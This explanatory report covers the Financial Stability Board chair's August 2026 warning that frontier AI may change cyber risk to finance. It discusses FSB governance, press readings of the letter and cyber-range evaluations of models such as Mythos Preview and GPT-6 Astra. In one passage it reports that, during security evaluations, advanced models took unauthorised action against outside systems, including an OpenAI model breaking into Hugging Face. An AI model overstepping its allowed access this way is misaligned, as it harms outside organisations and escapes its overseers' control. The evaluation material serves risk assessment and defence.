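# The Financial Stability Board chair's August 2026 warning on frontier AI and cyberattacks on finance

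## The Financial Stability Board, the G20 and the vocabulary of cyber risk

On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey. Bailey addressed it to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of the world's major economies. Much of the letter dealt with familiar worries, such as government debt, private lending and high asset prices. Bailey also raised a newer one, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the FSB's summary of the letter (2026), he warned that these models may be able to change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, and that this could undermine confidence across markets.

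Cyber risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from attacks on, or failures of, computer systems. Banks have managed it for decades, mostly as a problem for each bank alone. The FSB exists to deal with systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer serve the economy. Bailey's warning connects cyber risk to systemic risk. The office of FSB chair, from which he issued it, has considerable standing but almost no formal power.

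### What the FSB is and what it can do

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 countries set up the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in February 1999. Ten years later, during the global financial crisis, G20 leaders meeting in London re-established it under its present name and gave it a broader mandate. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) lists the member authorities, which come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China and Russia, and two European Union institutions. The British members are the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority; the American members are the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the bodies that write international financial standards are also members. One of these bodies is the Basel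 Committee, which sets the rules on bank capital. The FSB has a small secretariat in Basel, in the offices of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank that serves central banks.

Under the charter, the FSB assesses weaknesses in the global financial system, promotes the exchange of information between authorities, supports planning for cross-border crises and checks whether members keep their commitments. It cannot legislate, and under Article 23 the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Its decision-making body, the Plenary, acts by consensus. Members commit to implementing international standards and undergoing peer reviews, but the FSB can enforce these commitments only through peer pressure and by publishing reports on how well members keep them.

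Those sanctions work unevenly. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) argues that as long as the FSB remained a network of other bodies, those bodies would bear much of the responsibility for carrying out its decisions. In an interim review published in October, the FSB (2025) found that its members had not put the agreed G20 reforms into effect fully, promptly and consistently. Those reforms were mostly in the members' own field. Frontier AI is largely outside it, because nearly all the national authorities in the FSB are finance ministries, central banks or financial regulators, which do not usually decide how an AI company releases a model. When it announced the August letter, the FSB (2026) promised only to look at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise".

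Bailey has been governor of the Bank of England since 2020 and chair of the FSB since 1 July 2025, when he succeeded Klaas Knot, then head of the Dutch central bank. The chair serves a three-year term, renewable once, and is the FSB's principal spokesperson. When acting as chair, Bailey owes his duty entirely to the FSB and its members, so the August letter is not a statement of British policy. Under the FSB's charter, only the Plenary can adopt reports, standards and recommendations; the charter does not mention letters. Formally, then, the warning carries the authority of the chair's office rather than that of a text adopted by consensus, though the Plenary had discussed the same subject in June.

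The chair writes to the G20 before each of its finance meetings. In his first letter, in July 2025, Bailey called the ministers and governors the FSB's "principal sponsors" and set out his aims for his term. The key risks he listed were lending and investment outside the banks, the growth of private finance, and stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency. He did not list AI or cyber risk, but thirteen months later he called on governments to support safe model release as a priority.

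### The meeting in Asheville

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and hosted the finance ministers and central bank governors in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, dates the letter to 28 August, so the recipients probably had it over the weekend before they met.

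Neither the G20 nor the FSB can legislate, but the G20's members can. A finance minister can take a proposal home to a cabinet, and a central bank governor can often instruct banks directly. That makes the G20 a sensible place to send a request that financial regulators cannot meet alone. Agreeing on a text there is hard, however, because by convention every member must support a joint statement. Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026) reports that China's objections prevented one. The American hosts issued a statement in the chair's name instead.

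A footnote to the U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) lists by number the four paragraphs China objected to. Counted from the top, one covers the world economy and energy trade, two cover trade and savings imbalances, and one covers the treatment of sovereign debt. The passages on AI and the FSB were not in dispute, but they were brief and more hopeful in tone than Bailey's letter. The ministers and governors welcomed investment in AI as a source of productivity, recognised "the importance of addressing risks", including risks to the financial sector, and spoke of using AI to strengthen cyber resilience. They supported the FSB's work in general terms. The statement does not mention the release of frontier models.

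### A flaw at an imaginary bank

The argument about AI and cyber risk depends on a few technical terms, most of which describe stages in the history of a single flaw. For example, a medium-sized bank might move customer files with a program bought from an outside software company. Regulators call such a company a third-party provider, meaning an outside firm, often a cloud or software supplier, that financial firms depend on. If the program contains a mistake that an attacker could use, that mistake is a *vulnerability*.

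On 1 March a criminal group finds the vulnerability. To do damage, the group also needs an *exploit*, a working method of using the vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. Many vulnerabilities never have one, but the group has one for this vulnerability by 5 March. On 8 March it breaks into the bank's file server, and an hour later it moves to a second machine that holds payment records. That hour is the *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised system to others in the same network.

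The software company learns of the break-in on 12 March. It publicly discloses the vulnerability and, on the same day, releases a *patch*, a software change that removes it. Before installing the patch, the bank's engineers test it on spare machines, because a faulty change to a live payment system can stop payments as completely as an attack can. They finish testing on 20 March.

The *time to exploit* runs from the public disclosure of a vulnerability to its first confirmed use in a real attack. Here it is minus four days, because the attack came on 8 March and the disclosure on 12 March. A vulnerability that attackers exploit on or before the day of disclosure is a *zero-day*. The *exposure window* is the period when a working exploit exists and the firm has not installed the patch. For this bank it lasted fifteen days, from 5 March to 20 March.

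In a second version of the example, an honest researcher finds the vulnerability first and reports it privately to the software company, which discloses it and releases the patch on 12 March as before. The criminals read the public notice, have an exploit by 14 March and attack their first victim, another bank, on 15 March. The vulnerability is no longer a zero-day, the time to exploit is three days, and the imaginary bank's exposure window shrinks to six days, from 14 to 20 March.

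The two versions call for different defences. In the first, faster patching could not have prevented the break-in of 8 March, because no patch existed. The bank needs a way to notice the intruder, and *operational resilience*, the ability to keep or restore its essential services during a disruption. In the second, a bank that had installed the patch within a day would have been safe, so the outcome depends on whether the bank's engineers install it before the attackers get in. AI can help attackers or defenders in both cases, because the same skill finds vulnerabilities for criminals and researchers.

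The FSB's Cyber Lexicon (2023) is meant to give authorities and firms in different countries a shared language. The FSB states explicitly that it is not intended for interpreting contracts or international agreements. The 2023 update was part of an effort to make cyber incident reporting more consistent across countries. The word "vulnerability" still causes confusion because FSB documents use it both for a flaw in software and for a weak point in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing by hedge funds. "Weakness" is a safer word for the second meaning.

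### From the 2024 report to the June 2026 plenary

The FSB first took up cyber risk and AI as separate subjects. Its account of its earlier cyber work (2023) begins with an October 2017 survey of members' regulations, followed by the lexicon and, in October 2020, a set of effective practices for responding to and recovering from attacks. The FSB published its first report on AI and machine learning in financial services in November 2017, when regulators were interested in uses such as credit scoring and trading.

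The two subjects met in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the FSB published in November of that year, while Knot was still chair. It named four AI-related weaknesses that could increase systemic risk:

- dependence on a small number of outside suppliers of hardware, cloud services and ready-trained models
- markets moving together because many firms use the same models and data
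- cyber attacks
- models that firms cannot explain or whose data they cannot check

Under the third, the FSB said that attackers could use AI to strike more often and do more harm. It said that financial firms adopting AI would also give attackers more places to strike, because the new systems use a lot of data, accept new kinds of input and involve more specialised suppliers.

Cyber was one of the four weaknesses, and the report as a whole was about what happens when financial firms adopt AI. The FSB therefore suggested that authorities close the gaps in their data on AI use, check whether existing rules covered the four weaknesses, and improve their own skills. The report mentioned the threat from models that no bank had bought or installed only in its remark about attackers, while the August 2026 letter put that threat first.

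For more than a year, the FSB's emphasis stayed on AI adoption. In October 2025, at the request of the South African G20 presidency, it produced a further report on how authorities could monitor the use of AI, which repeated the four weaknesses identified in 2024. At that November's Plenary, members were concerned that disruptions at key financial institutions or technology providers could affect the whole system (FSB, 2025). Bailey would later describe the same spread from one firm to many, but the published account of the Plenary discussion did not connect this risk with attackers using AI.

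The discussion changed in April 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to only a limited group of organisations. The model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities alarmed regulators. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* describes the FSB gathering information about the model from its members during that month's IMF and World Bank meetings, to share with other regulators and central banks. FSB representatives discussed the matter amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to Mythos, which makes it harder for defenders to find out what the model would reveal about their own systems.

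Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that watches for new risks, was the official who spoke publicly about this. He told reporters that new AI capabilities increase the speed at which people could find and exploit vulnerabilities, which makes a mature cyber programme more important. But he said there was "no immediate cyber attack" and "no immediate crisis", and that officials still had work to do in judging how severe the risk was compared with those from private credit and the energy shock.

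Bailey's letter to the G20 for its meeting on 16 April 2026 reflects that ordering. It dealt with the conflict in the Middle East, which had made markets more volatile. The FSB's summary of the letter names three areas for closer monitoring: sovereign bond markets, asset valuations and private credit. AI is not among them, most likely because the FSB was still collecting information about Mythos that week.

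Frontier AI had become a more prominent concern by the time the Plenary met in London on 1 June 2026. The FSB's account of the meeting names the Middle East conflict and "the unveiling of powerful frontier AI models" as two new developments that had complicated the picture since November. Members thought the models might sharply increase cyber risks, and cautioned that hurried patching could add to the problem. The FSB presented AI as an addition to its older worries. Members were most concerned that several shocks might arrive together and trigger several weaknesses at once, and a wave of cyber attacks was now one of the possible shocks.

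The FSB also continued its earlier work on AI adoption. Later in June it consulted on twelve sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. Only the last two dealt with cyber, technology and third-party risks, as RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* reports. The final version went to the G20 in October, and safe adoption stayed on the agenda for 2027, according to the FSB announcement reproduced in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). A bank that followed all twelve practices, or used no AI at all, could still face an attacker using a frontier model.

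## What the letter says and how strongly it says it

Bailey sent the two-page letter on Friday 28 August, according to *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026), and the FSB published it three days later. He starts with the world economy and the markets. Most of the rest is about frontier AI, as SiliconANGLE noted in *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026).

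### The market warnings

The letter opens fairly calmly. According to the summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), Bailey finds that the financial system has stayed resilient through the economic shock from the Middle East conflict. But energy costs are still feeding inflation, borrowing has become more expensive, and prices in several markets have started to swing again. He thinks a "potentially disorderly correction", a sudden and chaotic fall in prices, could spread from one country to another.

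One reason is government debt. Governments are issuing a lot of it, at shorter maturities, so they have to refinance it more often, and some investors buy it with borrowed money. Another is private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-banks. Bailey worries about its ties to the rest of the financial system, about funds that may have to repay investors faster than they can sell their loans, and about how little outsiders can see of the market. He also thinks asset prices are stretched, particularly those of AI-related investments.

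Bailey's longest passage on markets, which Richter (2026) quotes in *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*, is about leverage, or investing with borrowed money. He says leverage has grown in the stock market, partly through hedge funds and partly through exchange-traded funds that borrow to multiply their gains. It now combines with high prices and with the growing investments that AI companies and hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres, make in each other. Leverage makes price falls worse, he writes, "as recent weeks have demonstrated", and a large shock, or several at once, could then set off many weaknesses together. The letter therefore discusses AI as an investment whose price might collapse before it discusses AI as a tool for attackers.

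### The argument about frontier AI

Bailey does not number his steps, but his argument about AI and cyber risk has six:

1. Frontier AI models show "increasingly sophisticated autonomy and problem-solving abilities", and also "threat capabilities".
2. These models may be able to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk materially, that is, by enough to matter.
3. Financial firms depend on a small number of third-party providers.
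4. The change in cyber risk could therefore undermine confidence across the whole market, well beyond the firm under attack.
5. The danger crosses borders. Disruption can travel through common technology providers, shared infrastructure and international business, and countries differ in their laws, their cyber defences and their capacity to recover.
6. Many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier models.

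The first four steps lead from what a model can do to a loss of confidence in markets. The third is especially important to the argument. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Bailey as saying that confidence could suffer "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". The fifth step gives the G20 a reason to care about defences in countries outside its membership, because a poorly prepared country is a danger to the others. Bailey adds that the differences between countries "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". The sixth supports what he asks of governments but has no bearing on how likely an attack is to shake the markets. A reader could accept the first five steps and still disagree with him about the remedy.

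Two of Bailey's expressions are vague. "Threat capabilities" probably means the skills of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, because he turns to cyber risk immediately afterwards. The "recent developments" that he says showed him the lack of protocols may be that summer's incidents at AI developers. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, discusses the letter alongside security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, during which advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. In one case, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" on the day the FSB published the letter. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* that Bailey did not address it directly.

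Bailey asks financial firms and their technology providers to:

- strengthen how they manage vulnerabilities, respond to attacks and recover from them
- prepare for more severe scenarios, in which several firms or a shared provider fail at the same time
- expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and adapt their processes for change, testing and recovery
- be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines
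- make sure that critical third-party providers are resilient too

He addresses the point about vulnerabilities and patching to the authorities as well. He mainly asks governments to take "appropriate steps" to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models around the world. He writes that this "should in my view be a priority".

### Where the hedges are

Bailey is more confident of some steps than of others. He states the first, third and sixth in the present tense: the models "are showing" new abilities, providers are highly concentrated, and many jurisdictions "do not have" protocols. He is firmer still about borders, writing that the risks "will not respect" them. He hedges the two steps that connect the abilities of AI models with harm to the financial system, writing "may have the ability" in the second and "could undermine" in the fourth.

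"May have the ability" is weaker than a simple "may". The models might not have the ability, and if they do, someone would still have to use it successfully before a bank was harmed. Even a successful attack might not cause a loss of market confidence. Bailey's sentence gives no probability or date, so it cannot serve as a forecast. Suppose a finance minister thought there was an even chance that frontier AI would change cyber risk materially, and a one-in-five chance that such a change would shake confidence across the system. The chance of both would be one in ten, which is more than enough to justify preparing, though the minister would still expect the crisis not to happen.

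The word "alter" is also neutral, since a change in speed or cost could help attackers or defenders, but the end of the sentence makes clear that Bailey fears a change for the worse. Elsewhere he acknowledges that frontier AI offers "significant opportunities" to strengthen cyber defence, and says that resilience and preparedness have to keep up with the models' capabilities.

Other authorities had already used stronger language. In May the British financial regulator, the FCA, issued a joint statement with the Treasury and the Bank of England, which Bailey runs. They wrote that the cyber capabilities of current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. Bailey names nearly the same three features in August, but the British authorities already treated them as established in May. The European Systemic Risk Board,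 the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, went further. Its July warning called the new capabilities a "paradigm shift" and a source of systemic risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

The British authorities' sentence in the May statement described what the models can do, while Bailey's was about cyber risk, which depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm they cause. A model could outperform a skilled attacker while the harm stayed the same, for instance because its developer restricted access or because defenders used it first. Bailey's "may" is therefore consistent with being sure about the capability and unsure about the risk, and need not be a retreat from the May statement.

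Accounts of the letter dropped some of its hedges. The Regulation Tomorrow summary changed Bailey's "may have the ability materially to alter" to "could fundamentally alter". In City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall) of AI*, Bailey says that there "was" a higher volume of vulnerabilities, but he had told firms and authorities to prepare for a threat environment with more of them.

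### Two readings of "most immediate concern"

The letter's most widely repeated phrase, "the most immediate concern", is ambiguous. Bailey uses it to describe the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk, in a sentence that begins "For the financial system". He may mean that cyber risk is the most pressing of the ways frontier AI could affect finance, or that AI-driven cyber risk is more pressing than every other threat to finance, including government debt and overpriced shares. Only the second reading would give a finance minister grounds to move staff and money from debt markets to cyber defence.

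The surrounding text favours the narrower reading. The sentence comes between one about the emergence of frontier AI models and one about speed, scale and economics, so frontier AI is already the subject. The opening words also fit this reading, because Bailey thinks frontier AI matters outside finance too. He mentions risks "for the financial sector and beyond" and benefits for "all sectors of the economy". He also says the models have "further complicated" the landscape, which suggests that he is adding them to the market risks. It would be odd for him to call a *potential* impact more immediate than leverage, which he says had been making price falls worse in recent weeks.

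The best evidence for the broader reading comes from the FSB itself. In a one-line description on its website, the FSB (2026) reports Bailey as saying that the impact on cyber risk is "the most immediate concern to the financial system", but omits the surrounding sentences. The key points of its press release also reverse the letter's order, putting frontier AI first and leverage last. Further down the release, however, the disputed sentence again directly follows the one about frontier AI models. The narrower reading fits the letter better, but the FSB's own publicity gave journalists grounds for the broader one.

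News reports worded the warning differently. Seers, reporting for the news agency Reuters, wrote that Bailey ranked AI's effect on cyber risk as the global financial system's most immediate concern. The Reuters headline carried by the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026), replaced "most immediate" with "top". The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, which cites Reuters, changed "concern" to "risk" and stated the ranking as fact. Investment Executive's *FSB warns of frontier AI threat* opens by describing the models themselves as the most urgent threat to the system and mentions cyber risk only in the next sentence.

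"Top" is a mistake on either reading, because "immediate" means that a concern may arrive soon, and a slower one, such as government debt, could still do more damage. Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability* kept the reference to time with "most pressing near-term threat", though it too ranked the threat above all others. The quotation in CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* is harder to defend. It has Bailey calling frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective", which appears to join the disputed sentence to the end of another sentence, about borders.

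A few outlets left out the ranking. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) reported only that the models posed a risk through cybersecurity. Scottish Financial News' *Andrew Bailey warns AI bubble could trigger global market crash* led with share prices. Richter was less respectful of the ranking, writing that "everything was on top of the list, so to speak."

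### A familiar kind of warning

Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* calls the focus on AI a departure from Bailey's previous two letters to the G20. But Muncaster, who writes for a cybersecurity magazine, says that "these warnings are not new" and lists the British joint statement, a May lecture by the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Fitzgerald calls Bailey the "latest high-profile figure" to speak up, after more than 1,300 technology employees signed an open letter saying that the world lacked the tools to pace AI progress deliberately.

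Bailey had also said much of it before. City AM's *Bank of England: Andrew Bailey warns AI models could ‘crack’ cyber systems* reports that he told a New York audience earlier in the year that Anthropic's Mythos could "crack" cybersecurity systems. In July he wrote in his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before their wider deployment. His August request to governments takes up the same theme.

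A long list of warnings is weaker evidence than it looks if the people giving them are not independent of one another. The Bank of England is behind two of these warnings, and others come from companies with something to sell. On 27 August, the day before the date on Bailey's letter, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, declared that "status quo security won't be enough". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they advised businesses to use frontier AI tools to defend themselves. Several of the signatories supply such tools. This does not prove bad faith, since the companies that build the models also know the most about them.

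Richter argued that the ministers and governors to whom the letter was addressed had long known about its risks and had encouraged or caused them. He blamed years of cheap money from central banks, including Bailey's. That criticism applies to debt, leverage and share prices, but it has little force against the cyber passage because central banks did not build the AI models.

On 1 September, the second day of the Asheville meeting, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the American hosts would press member countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. This position did not rule out what Bailey had asked for, because a government can write protocols for releasing models without creating a new body. But it made a joint G20 scheme less likely before the leaders' summit in Miami in December.

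## Autonomy and problem-solving: what the models can do

Bailey's argument begins with the autonomy and problem-solving abilities of frontier AI models. In a cyber attack, problem-solving is skill at a single step, such as finding a vulnerability in one program or writing an exploit for it. Autonomy is the number of linked steps a model completes without human help. The group that attacked the imaginary bank had to find a vulnerability, build an exploit, break into the file server and move on to the machine with the payment records. A model that could do any one of these after an expert had set up the task would be skilled, but an autonomous model would have to do all four in order without a person choosing the next step.

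A skilled model can still lack autonomy, because small chances of failure add up over a long attack. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and gets only one try. It would finish a four-step attack about two times in three, but a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time. If its success rate per step rose to 98%, it would finish the 32-step attack about half the time. In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others and a model can often try again. But a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes a long attack into one that often does. Autonomy matters for Bailey's argument because a model that needs an expert's help at every step can carry out only as many attacks as the expert has time to supervise.

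### Tests of single skills

Much of the best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government that has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. For single skills it uses what it calls narrow tasks. In many of them, a model has to find and use a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the tiers by the kind of person who could typically solve the tasks:

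- technical non-expert: someone with a technical background but little experience of security
- apprentice: one to three years' experience in security
- practitioner: three to ten years
- expert: more than ten years

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model succeeded 73% of the time. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. In its comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

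GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is too small to mean much. Mythos Preview's score changed by more than four points between the two reports, and the expert tier is small. A 70-task version of the set that AISI used in July had only eight expert tasks. The gap of about 16 points between these two models and GPT-5.4 is more likely to reflect a real difference.

### Tests of autonomy

AISI tests autonomy with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for multi-step attacks. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The leading models had ten attempts each and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the units of text that developers use to measure and price a model's input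 and output.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the first range, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5, which finished in three of ten attempts, and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It did so in three of ten attempts. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that range, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

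The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten is weak evidence of improvement by itself. With so few attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The result on Cooling Tower also suggests improvement, however. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release. A supervisor who reviews the risk only when a company announces a product could miss such a jump.

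GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether such a model lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

AISI's other measure of autonomy is the length of task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI warns that the trend line is not a forecast, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

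The research non-profit METR, which measures the same thing for software engineering, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. That fits AISI's explanation for the gains, which is that cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming (summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). If AISI is right, a developer could produce a model that is good at attacking networks without intending to.

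### What the spring tests left out

AISI acknowledged that its two ranges were easier than real networks. Nobody was defending them, and they lacked defensive software that many companies use. AISI did not penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. Every attempt began with the attacker already inside the network, so the ranges did not test whether a model could break in.

The missing alarms matter most for long attacks, because each step gives a bank's security team another chance to notice the intruder and disconnect a machine or cancel a password. If an intruder had a 5% chance of being noticed at each of 32 steps, the team would notice the attack about four times in five. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered. It could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended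 ones. The evidence doesn't cover a large bank with a round-the-clock security team, but some of the bank's small suppliers may be much closer to what AISI simulated.

Other features of the tests made the models look weaker than they were. AISI measured task length with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and fairly simple supporting software, partly to keep results comparable over the years. On the ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could expect better results.

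### The charge of exaggeration

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a software-security programme, Project Glasswing, because it considered the model dangerous. Some people suspected a sales pitch, since calling a product too powerful for general release also advertises it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a critic who thought the announcement seemed "overhyped". The critic objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much humans had helped find the vulnerabilities. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, found opinions ranging from warnings of possible damage in the hundreds of billions to the view that small open models could do much the same with the right setup.

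A commercial motive does not settle the matter, but the critic's two specific complaints were reasonable, and AISI's tests partly answered them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI had run the same tests on models since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors on equal terms. The model also worked without human help in AISI's ranges. The later GPT-5.5 results supported both sides. A competitor's model had similar abilities within weeks, which showed that Anthropic had not invented them for marketing, but also that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the first headlines had suggested. Sceptics added that no cyber catastrophe had followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5.

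In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes developing exploits from finding vulnerabilities, two skills that much of the argument had mixed together.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index for exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI said some people had seen no difference between the two models because some of the published results came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because both models were already near the maximum score on several of the benchmarks.

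The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but it may also reflect more spending, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Epoch AI could not rule out that earlier models would have found the same vulnerabilities if someone had spent as much on running them. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased.

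The sceptics' strongest example was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is an unusually hard test because so many people and programs had already searched it. Partner companies were more impressed by the model's work on other software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of vulnerability.

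Epoch AI concluded that the model's cyber capabilities were not just hype. It thought the practical improvement in finding vulnerabilities was probably that the model raised fewer false alarms and better judged which vulnerabilities were serious, saving human time. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism, was less sure. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50", but argued that the benchmarks on which the model looked less impressive were limited in what they tried to measure.

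The charge of exaggeration is therefore somewhat convincing for finding vulnerabilities and much less convincing for exploiting them. It is least convincing for autonomy, where the main evidence came from a government institute with no product to sell.

### Harder tests in autumn 2026

By the time Bailey wrote his letter, two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed the 32-step network on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In September OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and rated its cyber capability "Critical", by which it means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

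The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. One of its three sets of tests, FrontierCyber, uses current, real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. The new model solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
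| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most of the single tasks, which left little room for improvement. The success rate on multi-stage scenarios more than doubled, which suggests that much of the progress was in autonomy. Anthropic's published scores on the same scenarios, which Epoch AI had collected in June, were 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Evasion (avoiding detection) hardly changed, and it is the skill that matters most against a network with a security team.

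GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and in a modern phone. One of them, in a common browser, was less serious because Irregular had switched off a layer of protection that an attacker would normally also have to defeat. Irregular judged that the model could be a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not successfully attack a fully hardened target.

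AISI went further on 1 December with a new range, Zero Energy, which it had built to meet two objections to the old ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the simulated company had stronger security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. AISI designed the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, reviewed the design. The aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a path through such a network by itself.

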